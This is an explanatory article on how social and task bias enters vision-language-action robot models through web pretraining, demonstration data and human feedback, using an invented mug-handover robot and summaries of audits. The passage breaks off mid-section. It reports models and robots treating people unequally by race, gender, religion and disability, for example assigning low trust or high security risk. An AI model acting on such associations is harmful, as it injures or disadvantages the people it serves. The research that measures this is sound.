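# Where bias enters a robot-control model: training data, learned objectives and human feedback

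## How a robot-control model is built, and what counts as bias

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot to carry out. It is one kind of policy, the roboticist's word for the part of a system that turns sensor data and instructions into actions. The term VLA dates from 2023, when Google researchers published the RT-2 model, and VLAs have spread quickly since then. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) covers 38 VLAs for handling objects and 12 for navigation. Most of the recent ones have between three and seven billion parameters.

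Engineers build a robot-control model in stages, each with its own data, and a systematic error can enter at any stage. The symptom looks much the same whatever the source. The robot does something wrong, or does it wrong only for some people.

The example here is an imaginary household robot whose job is to hand things to people, and all figures given for it are invented. It has one arm and a camera on a mast. Someone says "pass me the mug" and holds out a hand.

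### The build in order

The build starts with a vision-language model, usually one already trained on images and text from the web, that can answer questions about pictures. Once it is part of a VLA, engineers call it the backbone. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), whose robots fold laundry and make espresso, both started from Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters. At this stage, the handover robot's model learns what a mug is, along with whatever the web associates with the kinds of people who will be holding out a hand.

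The next stage of training uses demonstrations, which are recordings of the task, usually made by a person steering the robot. Each moment of a recording holds the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions (together, the observation o), plus the actions the operator took next (A, usually a short chunk of them). Training adjusts the network to make the operator's actions as probable as possible given the observation. It does this by maximising the average of log π(A | o) over the recordings, where π is the policy. The resulting policy imitates the operator, but the formula doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task.

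The 2024 model π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and LingBot-VLA, from 2026, on about 20,000, according to Kadam and Parsa. Fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on the target robot or task, normally follows, sometimes with only about 50 demonstrations. A few models, such as VLA-Adapter and VLA-0, skip the large robot dataset and go straight from the backbone to training on the task, though their best results come from simulation. Robot training also overlaps with the first stage, because builders often keep mixing in web data so that the backbone retains what it learned. Some also stop the new action module's training signal from reaching the backbone, a technique called knowledge insulation.

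At this point the robot can act, and people can judge what it does. In the textbook version, a person watches two handovers and picks the better one, and this choice is called a preference label. The labels are used to train a reward model, which gives each behaviour a single score, higher for the kind of behaviour people picked. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the policy tries the task repeatedly, the reward model scores each try, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it from early control problems to ChatGPT, which made it famous.

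Builders rarely train the policy to maximise the score alone. They often also penalise it for departing from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before this stage. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π∗0.6 and π0.7, describes one variant in which the new policy receives the VLA's proposed action as an input and learns to edit it while staying close to the original.

A deployed model takes in images and requests and outputs movements. Deployment is often also another round of data collection, although in principle the model has finished learning by then. Amin and colleagues let the robot work, collected its attempts and operators' corrections, and retrained the model on all of this data. They started each round of retraining from the pretrained model, which they found helped avoid drift.

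### Which stages current systems use

Few published robot models go through that whole sequence. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is the default way to adapt a VLA, and of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, only seven are trained in any distinctive way after pretraining. The methods used for these seven include more efficient fine-tuning recipes, expert-corrected practice runs and reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. Kadam and Parsa list none of the seven as using preference-based RLHF. They left out systems announced without technical details, so this finding covers only published methods.

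π∗0.6 comes closest, and it is worth seeing how it differs. Nobody compares two behaviours. Each attempt gets one label, success or failure, and the reward follows mechanically: minus 1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A second network learns to predict the reward still to come. If an action turned out sufficiently better than that network expected, the policy sees the words "Advantage: positive" beside it in training, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". At run time the operators simply ask for positive. Amin and colleagues report that the method more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate.

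Human judgment still enters training indirectly. When an expert takes over the controls, the training code marks the expert's actions as positive regardless of how they turned out. The paper calls this reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but later acknowledges that even experts "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions".

π0.7 uses another kind of judgment again. People give recorded attempts a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes. Ai and colleagues put those labels into the prompt during training, so that bad attempts can teach the model what bad attempts look like. At run time the prompt asks for high quality and no mistakes. There is no reward model at all. In *ExToken* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on VLAs, the only reward is a success-or-failure signal at the end of each attempt.

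Preference-based training for robots exists mostly as research methods that have not yet reached the large generalist models. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name the qualities on which they compare behaviours, and a single reward model learns to score whichever quality the user specifies. When a person takes over from the robot, *PreferenceFlow* (2026) treats the person's action as preferred to the one the robot would have taken from the same starting point. The score learned from these comparisons steers the robot as it runs, without changing the underlying policy.

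"Human feedback" sometimes comes from models rather than people. *CoRe* (2026) relies on feedback from vision-language models, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a broad review, describes preference-based reinforcement learning as a technique in which such models produce the preferences, with little or no human help. This is cheap, but the judging model and the model underlying the policy are both trained on web data, so the feedback stage could miss an error they share. Anyone assessing a particular robot should therefore find out early what form the judgments took and who or what made them.

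### Bias and noise

Here, a bias is a systematic error that remains even with more data of the same kind, unlike noise, which is random error that averages out.

Suppose the operators who steer the handover robot aim a mug at the middle of a waiting palm and miss to the left or right by about 2 cm, at random (invented figures, as are all those below for this robot). The average over 100 demonstrations will be off by about 0.2 cm, and over 10,000 by about 0.02 cm. That is noise. Now suppose a bent camera bracket makes every operator aim 3 cm too far left. The average is 3 cm off after 100 demonstrations and still 3 cm off after a million. The expected squared error of the average is

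bias² + variance / n

which here comes to 9 + 4/n square centimetres for n demonstrations. Only the second term shrinks.

The words "of the same kind" matter in that definition. Ten thousand more recordings made with the bent bracket would not reduce the 3 cm error, but a few dozen made with a straight one would reveal it.

With preference labels the distinction is harder to see, because people disagree with each other and with themselves, and the usual model of their choices allows for that. It is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each behaviour a score r. Then the probability that a person prefers B to A is

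P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 0 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers B is 2.718 / (1 + 2.718), or about 73%. Scores of 5 and 6 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To fit a reward model, engineers look for the scores that make the choices people made most probable. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

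So when B really is better by 1, the model predicts that about 27% of judges will still pick A. This is noise, and more labels reduce its effect on the estimate. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons of the same two handovers, and about 0.02 with 10,000.

In a variation on this example, the two handovers are equally good by the true reward, meaning what the designers want to maximise. But the arm moves faster in B, and speed impresses the judges enough to add 1 to how good B seems, so they pick B 73% of the time. The labels look exactly as they did when B really was better, and the fitted scores put B ahead by 1 with the same small standard error. Ten thousand more labels would make the engineers more confident in this lead without correcting it.

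There is a middle case, in which judges disagree because their preferences differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes the judgments behind RLHF as noisy and potentially heterogeneous, meaning that people may want different things. Some like an object placed firmly in the palm, while others like to reach for it. Averaging over many judges converges on what that pool of judges wants, which may not be what the people in the house want.

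### Social bias and task bias

The bent bracket causes a task bias, which is a systematic error in how the robot does its job. The robot puts the mug 3 cm to the left of everyone's palm, so nobody has been treated unfairly yet.

Task biases can be severe. In LIBERO-Plus, a stress test built on a popular simulated benchmark, changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut the success rate from about 95% to under 30%, according to Kadam and Parsa. The affected models had learned to depend on the camera's position.

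Social bias means treating groups of people differently without good reason. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) mainly use "bias" in this sense in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*. They consider it justified for a robot to recognise a disability and adapt to it, if the developers can defend the different treatment. By the same standard, the handover robot should hold a mug lower for someone in a wheelchair.

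A single fault can be both kinds at once. Suppose the team recorded every demonstration with standing adults in front of a camera 1.4 m off the floor. An open palm always appeared in the same horizontal band of the image, so the policy learned the shortcut of letting go when something hand-like appears in that band. In testing, handovers succeed 94% of the time with standing people and 58% with people in wheelchairs. Somebody then lowers the camera by 45 cm, changes nothing else, and repeats the test with the same people. Success drops to 60% for standing people and rises to 91% for people in wheelchairs. (These numbers, again, are invented.)

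The robot works less well for wheelchair users because the model depends on camera position, which is a purely technical fault. An engineer checking robustness could find only the dependence on the camera, while an auditor checking fairness could find only the gap between groups, and they could report these as unrelated problems. They might also fix them differently. Recording seated people at the original camera height would probably close the gap, but the model would still depend on camera position, and the problem could return when a customer mounts the camera on a shelf.

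The same bias is more dangerous in a robot than in a chatbot. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot's bias can cause immediate and irreversible physical harm. Its example is a hypothetical peacekeeping robot that injures a passer-by, but a robot that drops a mug of hot tea could also injure someone.

### Four levels that overlap

Londoño and colleagues sort the ways social bias gets into robot learning into four levels.

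- **Data.** The recordings leave some people out or carry old prejudices. Training then favours the larger groups, because that raises the overall score.
- **Model.** The network ties its actions to a protected trait that nobody gave it as an input. A navigation model trained on human walking paths can encode gender, even if a person looking at the same paths could not tell.
- **Implementation.** The trouble starts after release. The home differs from the lab, or the robot adapts to whoever uses it most.
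- **Social structure.** Developers and institutions bring their own assumptions, including assumptions about who the users are.

Much of the survey rests on scenarios and on evidence from other parts of machine learning, and it describes research on fairness in robot learning as being at an early stage. It also predates RT-2 and assumes a simple pipeline of one dataset, one round of training and then use. A VLA is built from web data, demonstrations and often human judgments, so "data level" can refer to three different parts of the process, each with different people responsible.

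Londoño and colleagues warn that the biases they describe are interconnected and that often more than one is at work. Their classification reflects this, since five of its nine sources of bias fall under two levels. Historical bias, for instance, falls under both data and social structure. They keep the levels anyway because, they argue, a team needs some way to target fixes at a particular bias.

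The wheelchair fault shows how hard it can be to target one source of bias. The recordings include no seated people, which is a data problem. The policy learned to rely on one band of the image, which is a model problem. The severity of the fault depends on where the camera is placed in a particular home, which is an implementation problem. Whoever planned the weeks of recording sessions also didn't consider that a user might be seated.

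## Choosing a pretrained model: social bias learned from web data

A team building a handover robot chooses a pretrained model before recording any demonstrations, and that model already contains associations learned from web data. These associations can lead to social bias, meaning that the robot may serve, trust or avoid people differently because of how they look or how someone has described them.

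### How an association becomes an action

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI published in 2021, is a clear example of how a model can learn social bias from web data. It turns each picture and each piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Training on captioned web images moves the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together, so the closeness of two vectors serves as a score for how well the text fits the picture. If web captions use "doctor" for men more often than for women, the vector for "doctor" ends up closer to the vectors for pictures of men's faces.

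Konavoor, Dandekar and Panat (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, looked for such associations in an encoder of this type. Using 220 photographs of faces and 150 short phrases about jobs and activities, they measured which phrases the encoder placed closer to men's faces and which to women's. For comparison, they estimated how much association would appear by chance if the model had no gender pattern.

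Some robot systems use scores like these to decide what to do. The software scores each object or action against the instruction, and the robot carries out the winner:

chosen action = the a with the highest score(a, instruction)

The size of the lead doesn't matter under that rule. Suppose the handover robot is told to give the mug to the doctor, and a man and a woman are both waiting in ordinary clothes. The man's face matches "doctor" with an average score of 0.26 and the woman's with 0.25 (invented figures again). Lighting and posture change the scores from scene to scene, so the man's lead varies around 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the lead is normally distributed, he gets the mug 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.005, he gets it 98% of the time. The association is no stronger in the second case, but the lead varies less, so the woman scores higher less often.

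Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) don't score a list of options, so a social association learned from web data would have to act through the features that the backbone computes from the image and text. It could still affect which person the robot arm moves toward.

### Blocks with faces on them

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate this bias in a robot system. It audited CLIPort, a 2021 method in which a robot arm learns from demonstrations to pick things up and put them down. CLIPort contains a frozen copy of CLIP, so the robot training did not change CLIP's weights.

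Hundt and colleagues ran 1.3 million trials with a simulated robot arm. In each trial, two blocks lay in front of the arm, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person. The people in the photographs had classified their own race and sex, and the two people shown in a trial always came from different race-and-sex groups. The command was "pack the [description] block in the brown box", with 62 variants whose descriptions ranged from colours and jobs to slurs. The robot could take up to three actions, so it could pack both blocks, one or neither. The researchers counted how often it packed each block.

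Averaged over all commands, the biggest divide was between men and women. The robot packed women's blocks less often than men's, by 4.6 percentage points for White people, 5.7 for Asian people, 7.7 for Latino people and 8.8 for Black people. It packed Black women's blocks least often, 11.7 points less than Asian men's. Hundt and colleagues describe a racial hierarchy with White people at the top, which fits their figures for women. It fits the figures for men less well, because White, Asian and Latino men were within a point of each other and only Black men were lower, by two to three points.

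The results for single commands need more careful interpretation. In this selection, the rate for White men is set at 100 for every command, and an asterisk marks a change that Hundt and colleagues found statistically significant.

| Face on the block | "block" | "doctor block" | "homemaker block" | "criminal block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 95.8 | 83.5* | 92.4 | 88.6 |
| Asian women | 92.4 | 82.7* | 92.8 | 103.2 |
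| Latina women | 87.3 | 80.1 | 96.8* | 80.9 |
| Black women | 80.4 | 77.7 | 100.0* | 80.5 |
| Black men | 97.0 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 106.4 |

The "homemaker" result is solid because adding the word made the robot choose Black and Latina women's blocks about as often as White men's, when it had chosen them much less often before. The "doctor" result is real but limited, since the robot already chose women's blocks less often than men's on the plain command, and the further drop is significant only for White and Asian women.

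The paper's lead example, "criminal", is the weakest of the three. Hundt and colleagues write that the robot chose Black men's blocks about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person". Their own test gives p = 0.10, so chance could explain the rise. (They name "person block" as the baseline for these tests, but the p-values only make sense as comparisons with plain "block".)

It is also uncertain how much of this comes from CLIP. The audit covered only one method and did not compare it with a matching robot without CLIP, so some of the gap could come from CLIPort's own training on tabletop objects.

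### Commands with no right answer

The command "pack the block" has a correct response, since both blocks qualify, whoever is pictured on them. But the robot packed Black women's blocks about a fifth less often than White men's. "Pack the person block" arguably has a correct response too, but the robot left Black women's blocks untouched in 33.5% of trials, compared with 18.3% for White men's. These are ordinary task failures, and packing everyone's block would have corrected them.

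"Pack the criminal block" is different because nothing in a portrait shows whether someone has committed a crime. A robot that packed portraits from every group at the same rate would show no disparity, but it would still be labelling strangers as criminals. "Doctor" has the same problem, though the label is more flattering. Hundt and colleagues argue that the right response to such commands may be to stop and refuse.

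Hundt and colleagues counted a trial as a refusal if the robot took no action throughout it. CLIPort was recorded as refusing in 33% of trials, but an arm with its emergency stop pressed would score 100% on this measure. The 33% probably overstates the number of real refusals. The researchers knew of no existing method that could refuse a harmful instruction outright, so in many of those trials the arm presumably just failed to pick anything up.

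Newer vision-language models can decline to answer, at least in text. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested how often they do, without involving a robot. The study gave eight models 1,505 face photographs with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions supplied the evidence, for instance by stating that a candidate was qualified. Others asked for something no face can show, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell".

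Llama-3.2-Vision gave an unsupported answer to 99% of the unanswerable questions. The gap between groups was only 0.7 percentage points, so an audit that checked those questions only for unequal treatment would have passed it. The best model, Ovis2.5, gave an unsupported answer 5.4% of the time, but its gap between groups was about ten times as large, at 7.1 points. Anyone comparing backbones therefore needs both the rate of unsupported answers and the gap between groups.

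### People described in words

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied decisions about people instead of box packing. They followed SayCan, a method in which a language model chooses a robot's next step. The prompt describes the situation and stops just before the decision, and the model computes how probable each option is as the next words. SayCan also factors in the robot's chance of completing each step, but Azeem and colleagues treated that chance as equal for all options, so the language model's probabilities alone determined the choice.

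Azeem and colleagues tested two models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and the small open model Mistral 7B. One prompt asked about standing distance, with the options CLOSE, MODERATE and FAR. Others asked how much to trust a co-worker, how dirty an office would be, how much of a security risk someone posed and how urgently to rescue them. The researchers kept each prompt fixed and changed only the description of the person, by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age. No robot moved in these tests, which recorded the choices that a robot built this way would have acted on.

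In the trust task, Mistral 7B gave LOW trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone, barely more than the one in three expected with no preference. Although this was nearly a tie, the top-score rule made LOW the model's answer for people described as Black, Brown, Nigerian, Vietnamese or nonspeaking and, unexpectedly, for Americans. GPT-3.5, by contrast, rarely favoured a harmful option, but gave it a probability close to 1 when it did. It gave low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed.

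Mistral 7B assigned a probability of 0.7 or more to HIGH security risk for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people, while GPT-3.5 assigned a probability near zero for almost everyone. GPT-3.5 predicted that autistic people would want the robot FAR away, and Mistral 7B predicted the same for Jewish people and atheists. The pattern was mostly reversed for rescue priority, where GPT-3.5 gave LOW priority to White, able-bodied and cisgender people. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, since disasters tend to harm other groups more.

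Azeem and colleagues found that the model predicted a dirty room when the prompt contained the word "Gypsy" but not when it contained "Romani". Both words refer to the same people, though many Romani people regard "Gypsy" as a slur. The difference must therefore come from the text that surrounds each word in the web training data.

The main limit of the study is that the prompt always stated who the person was. A robot with a camera doesn't receive the words "a Jewish person". Azeem and colleagues assume that a conversation or a vision module has supplied the description, and they don't address whether it would be accurate. Each task also had only one wording. The calculation gives the same result every time it runs, but a reworded prompt might produce a different ranking.

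More recent models have the same problem in at least one robot task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 to choose a route for a delivery robot, using map data from a real building. The robot had to take a confidential document to one of two personnel officers with equally distant offices, Tom (25 and Asian) or Mary (55 and American). Across 100 runs, the models consistently sent the robot to Mary, whatever kind of leave the document concerned.

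Name, gender, age and nationality all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. When Liu and colleagues randomly scrambled these details before the model saw them, the choices evened out. They would have stayed uneven if the model were just picking whoever came second on the list.

### People shown only in a picture

A robot perceives people mostly through its camera. Ordinary photographs are a poor way to test how a face alone affects a model, because clothes, background and lighting also differ from person to person. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by editing real photographs so that only the face changed. They made ten versions of each of 48 photographs, covering five racial groups and two genders. This counterfactual test is imperfect because the editing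 can also change apparent age or expression.

Chen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again without a robot. In one task, the model had to choose between two versions of the same photograph. The models favoured men when asked who earned more, and women when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

The choices were often lopsided. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two groups, it chose the favoured group about 93% of the time on average for income and about 68% for safety. A robot must make a similar choice between people when two of them reach for the one mug it is holding.

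Background accounts for part of the difference that other tests measure. On a salary question, Gemini's answers differed more between men and women when the photographs came from an uncontrolled collection than when only the face varied. Someone auditing a model with ordinary photographs could therefore mistake an effect of the clothes for an effect of the face.

### What refusals hide

Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of their paired comparisons, mostly because the models refused to answer. Refusals are far more common in older tests. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sampled prompts from four existing benchmarks, which ask things like whether the person pictured is a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between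 81% and 100%. That leaves few answers to compare, and a model could look fair because it refused most of the prompts.

Hirota and colleagues got around this by attaching a face photograph, with a note saying it showed the user, to requests to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer an exam question. This reduced refusals to zero. None of these requests depends on the user's gender or race, so any systematic difference in the responses between groups counts as bias.

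All 20 models tested showed differences. Stories written for men included more mechanics and those for women more nurses, and explanations of computer science terms used more jargon for men and for White users. The exam gaps were small, and a finite sample will almost always show some gap by chance, so they are weaker evidence than the stories.

Two of the models Hirota and colleagues tested belong to the Gemma 3 family, which also supplied the backbone for π∗0.6 and π0.7. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (maximum difference), the story scores for gender were 42.7 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, 21.6 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 14.5 for GPT-5. The robots use the 4-billion-parameter version, which the study did not test, but these results are still about the closest available evidence on bias inside a working VLA.

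A backbone's refusals give a robot builder little protection. A VLA outputs movements rather than text, so it has no equivalent of "I can't answer that" unless someone has trained it to hold still. The title of a 2026 paper, *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, suggests that current VLAs are bad at holding still. The association that the refusal hid may remain in the features that the policy uses, and a later section discusses whether it survives fine-tuning.

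### No direct test of a current VLA

No published study appears to compare how a current VLA behaves with different people in front of it. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) comes closest. It tests π0 among other systems, but for visual bias, which is a task bias. *Encoding Inequity* (2025) studies demographic bias in caregiving robots, but those robots run on language models.

The evidence of social bias in current VLAs is therefore indirect. A simulated arm using a frozen 2021 image-text model treated faces unequally, language models made unequal choices about people described in words, and vision-language models still respond to faces in ways they shouldn't. Some of this bias probably affects a robot's movements, but nobody knows how much.

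Bias scores from the backbone alone are a poor substitute for the missing test. Hirota and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's bias on one of their tasks and its bias on another, so a good score on stories is weak evidence that a robot will hand over mugs without bias. A team could run a first test without a robot by editing only the face in recorded camera frames and checking whether the VLA's predicted movements change.

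### Whether correcting disparities is enough

Hundt and colleagues conclude that "merely correcting disparities will be insufficient". They want teams to pause, rework or even wind down methods that act out stereotypes until someone can prove them safe, effective and just. They argue that a robot that accepts any sentence can receive harmful commands nobody thought to test, so repairing the known ones leaves all the others. They also argue that equal treatment is the wrong goal for commands like "pack the criminal block". The Llama result from Khazaie and colleagues supports this second point, since that model was nearly even-handed but almost always wrong to answer.

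The best evidence on measuring and correcting this bias comes from Liu and colleagues. They define unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between the expected burdens of people with different attributes. Equal burdens give 0, and if one person gets the job 80% of the time and the other 20%, the result is ln 4, about 1.39. Scrambling the personal details provably limits this number, and more scrambling lowers the limit, though never quite to zero. In their experiments, scrambling made the choices of every model they tried fairer, without retraining.

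That repair works because the details were text. Software can scramble the word "Asian" in a staff record much more easily than it can scramble a face in front of a camera. Some details are also relevant to the task, such as a wheelchair when a robot hands someone an object. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this tension for tasks that depend on who the person is.

Hirota and colleagues argue more broadly for continuous monitoring. The proprietary models in their study were less biased on average than the open ones, and the researchers suggest that repeated testing and updating after release may be part of the reason. This is plausible, but the companies disclose too little about their training for anyone to separate the effect of these updates from other causes.

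The emergency-stop comparison is also a weaker criticism than it seems, because it only works for commands that a robot should refuse. A stopped arm scores perfectly on the "criminal" command, but it also fails at legitimate tasks such as handing someone a mug.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Hundt and colleagues recommend restricting what a system accepts to a range small enough to audit, and they allow that their objection might not apply to a model trained and exhaustively tested for one narrow setting. A handover robot that understands only "pass me the" and the name of an object would not accept an instruction containing "criminal". Any remaining gaps would be like those for "pack the block", where there is a right answer and correction makes sense. But VLAs appeal to buyers largely because of the promise that they will follow any instruction, and a company that sells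 one on that promise can't restrict its instructions this way.

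## Collecting robot demonstrations: gaps and misleading correlations

After choosing a backbone, the team records demonstrations, which commonly have two faults. They leave out some kinds of homes, bodies, objects or ways of moving, and they contain factors that vary together by accident. For example, the camera angle may predict which task the robot should do. Missing people can cause social bias, while accidental correlations and missing mugs or kitchens usually cause task bias.

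Missing cases do harm because training maximises the network's average fit to the recordings. A situation that nobody recorded doesn't affect this average, so training doesn't directly shape what the robot does there, and a rare situation affects it only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the handover recordings show a seated person and the rest show a standing one. A change to the network that improves the fit by 0.01 on every standing recording raises the average even if it worsens the fit by 0.4 on every seated one.

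### Where people record demonstrations

Recording demonstrations with a real robot is slow, so a few people in a few places often produce a whole dataset. Five full-time operators recorded the 10,689 demonstrations for *MolmoAct* (2025) over two months, following strict protocols.

China has built special facilities for this work. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports more than 70 robot training grounds at the end of June 2026, most of them in the Yangtze River Delta, the Pearl River Delta and the area around Beijing. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre where 40 trainers, with an average age of just over 20, work in dozens of staged scenarios and produce more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day.

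If young trainers also play the person receiving a mug, a handover dataset could include few hands that shake or have trouble closing. Common standards can narrow the range of movement further. Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026) describes a base that uses motion capture to set benchmarks for precise and smooth movement. The centre that runs it also released RoboMIND, a dataset with over 6 million downloads, so one organisation's practices can affect many models.

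Recording demonstrations without a robot is cheaper and can be done in more places. The dataset for *RDT2* (2026) contains about 10,000 hours from more than 100 homes, recorded with a handheld gripper. Some of these homes were showrooms and mock-up apartments, but paid contributors also recorded in private homes. Other projects have people film their own hands with a head-mounted camera. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) compares such collections with robot data, and the datasets vary widely.

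| Dataset | Recorded with | Places | People recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | robot arm | 564 scenes in 52 buildings | 50 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | head camera | 45 home kitchens | 37 |
| Ego4D | head camera | 74 locations in 9 countries | 931 |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | phone worn on the head | 15,548 workplaces and homes | 12,227 |

Variety in the demonstrations matters more than the number of hours. Amirian and colleagues cite Lin and co-authors (2025), who found that policies worked better in new surroundings as the number of training environments and objects grew, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Film of human hands can only partly replace robot data. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports experiments across several laboratories in which more human data generally improved robot policies, but the benefit depended on how well the data matched what the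 robot had to learn.

### Who and what is still missing

A count of contributors doesn't show their ages, heights or disabilities. All 12,227 contributors could be standing adults with two steady hands.

Filtering the data can also exclude some people and activities. To protect privacy, Amirian and colleagues remove footage that shows children or other people's faces, which probably removes many handovers between people. Their software also requires both hands to be visible in a minimum share of frames. This requirement makes sense for teaching robots to handle objects, but it would probably exclude someone who works with one hand. Together, the filters could leave a team training a robot to hand over objects with very few relevant examples, even in thousands of hours of video.

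The objects missing from robot demonstrations often depend on where the demonstrations were recorded. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes an Indian company, Objectways, that films household chores in a mock three-bedroom house. Many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, which survive a hard grip and a fall. An employee told NPR that a robot trained on steel plates could smash the ceramic ones common in America, so the company also pays Americans to film their own housework. If a robot breaks plates mainly in one group's homes, it has a social bias as well as a task bias.

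The instructions have gaps too. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited the wording in several widely used robot datasets. RT-1, a Google dataset of kitchen tasks, has more than 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are distinct, and these use only 49 different words. By comparison, over 99% of the instructions in Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots, are unique. In every dataset they studied, fewer than 1% of the commands contain a negation, as in "pass me the mug, not the glass". Wanna and colleagues suspect that the repetition encourages models to memorise, but they didn't test whether it causes failures.

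Demonstrations of caregiving are also scarce. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a plan to publish demonstrations of assistive tasks that care providers teach a robot over several visits to a home.

### How the camera gives away the task

Pooling data from many laboratories to fill gaps can introduce misleading correlations. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of more than a million recorded episodes, combines datasets from laboratories that each had their own robots, rooms, cameras and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one dataset, and that the images from each dataset form largely separate clusters.

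In a collection like this, the background often identifies the laboratory, and the laboratory narrows down the task, so a policy can use the background as a shortcut for guessing the task. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The two tasks come from different datasets in the collection.

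To measure how strong such a correlation is, they use mutual information. Let u be a factor that should decide the action, such as the position of the mug, and v a factor that shouldn't, such as the camera viewpoint. The entropy H of a factor measures its variety in bits: a factor with one possible value has 0 bits, two equally likely values give 1 bit and four give 2. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that v reveals about u. Xing and colleagues normalise it:

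normalized I = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

A result of 0 means that the viewpoint reveals nothing about the position, and 1 means that each determines the other.

Now suppose two laboratories each supply half the data. They share no mug positions and no viewpoints, but within each laboratory the two factors vary independently. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made the recording, and nothing else about the position. This is a choice between two equally likely options, so I(u, v) = 1 bit. The total entropy of the positions is the average of the entropies in the two laboratories plus 1 bit for which laboratory it is:

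H(u) = (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2 + 1

The same holds for the viewpoints. Substituting both into the definition gives

normalized I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the laboratories, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

If each laboratory used one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the position. If each used four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 4/12, or 0.33.

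Although the value drops to 0.33, the viewpoint still provides exactly 1 bit of information. That bit used to narrow two possible positions to one, but now it narrows eight to four, so the policy has to get the other 2 bits from the scene itself to find the mug. Variety within each laboratory therefore makes the shortcut less useful without removing it.

Removing the correlation between object position and camera viewpoint requires overlap in the positions and viewpoints that laboratories use. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the normalized measure of this correlation, which falls to 0 once the laboratories share all their positions and viewpoints. The limit can fail when laboratories use the same positions and viewpoints in different proportions. Suppose laboratory 1 puts the mug on the left in 90% of its recordings and, independently, uses a high camera in 90%, while laboratory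 2 does each in only 10%. They share every position and viewpoint, so the limit is 0, but the actual value is about 0.32. A few shared recordings therefore protect against the correlation less than the limit implies.

The measure also can't detect missing cases. In the wheelchair example, the camera height never varied, so the normalized figure would have been 0 even though the policy depended on that height.

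### Two bags and two cameras

Xing and colleagues also tested the idea on a real robot arm with two cameras. The left camera filmed all 20 demonstrations of putting a bag of tissues on a plate, and the right camera filmed all 20 of putting a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction should have determined which one the robot took.

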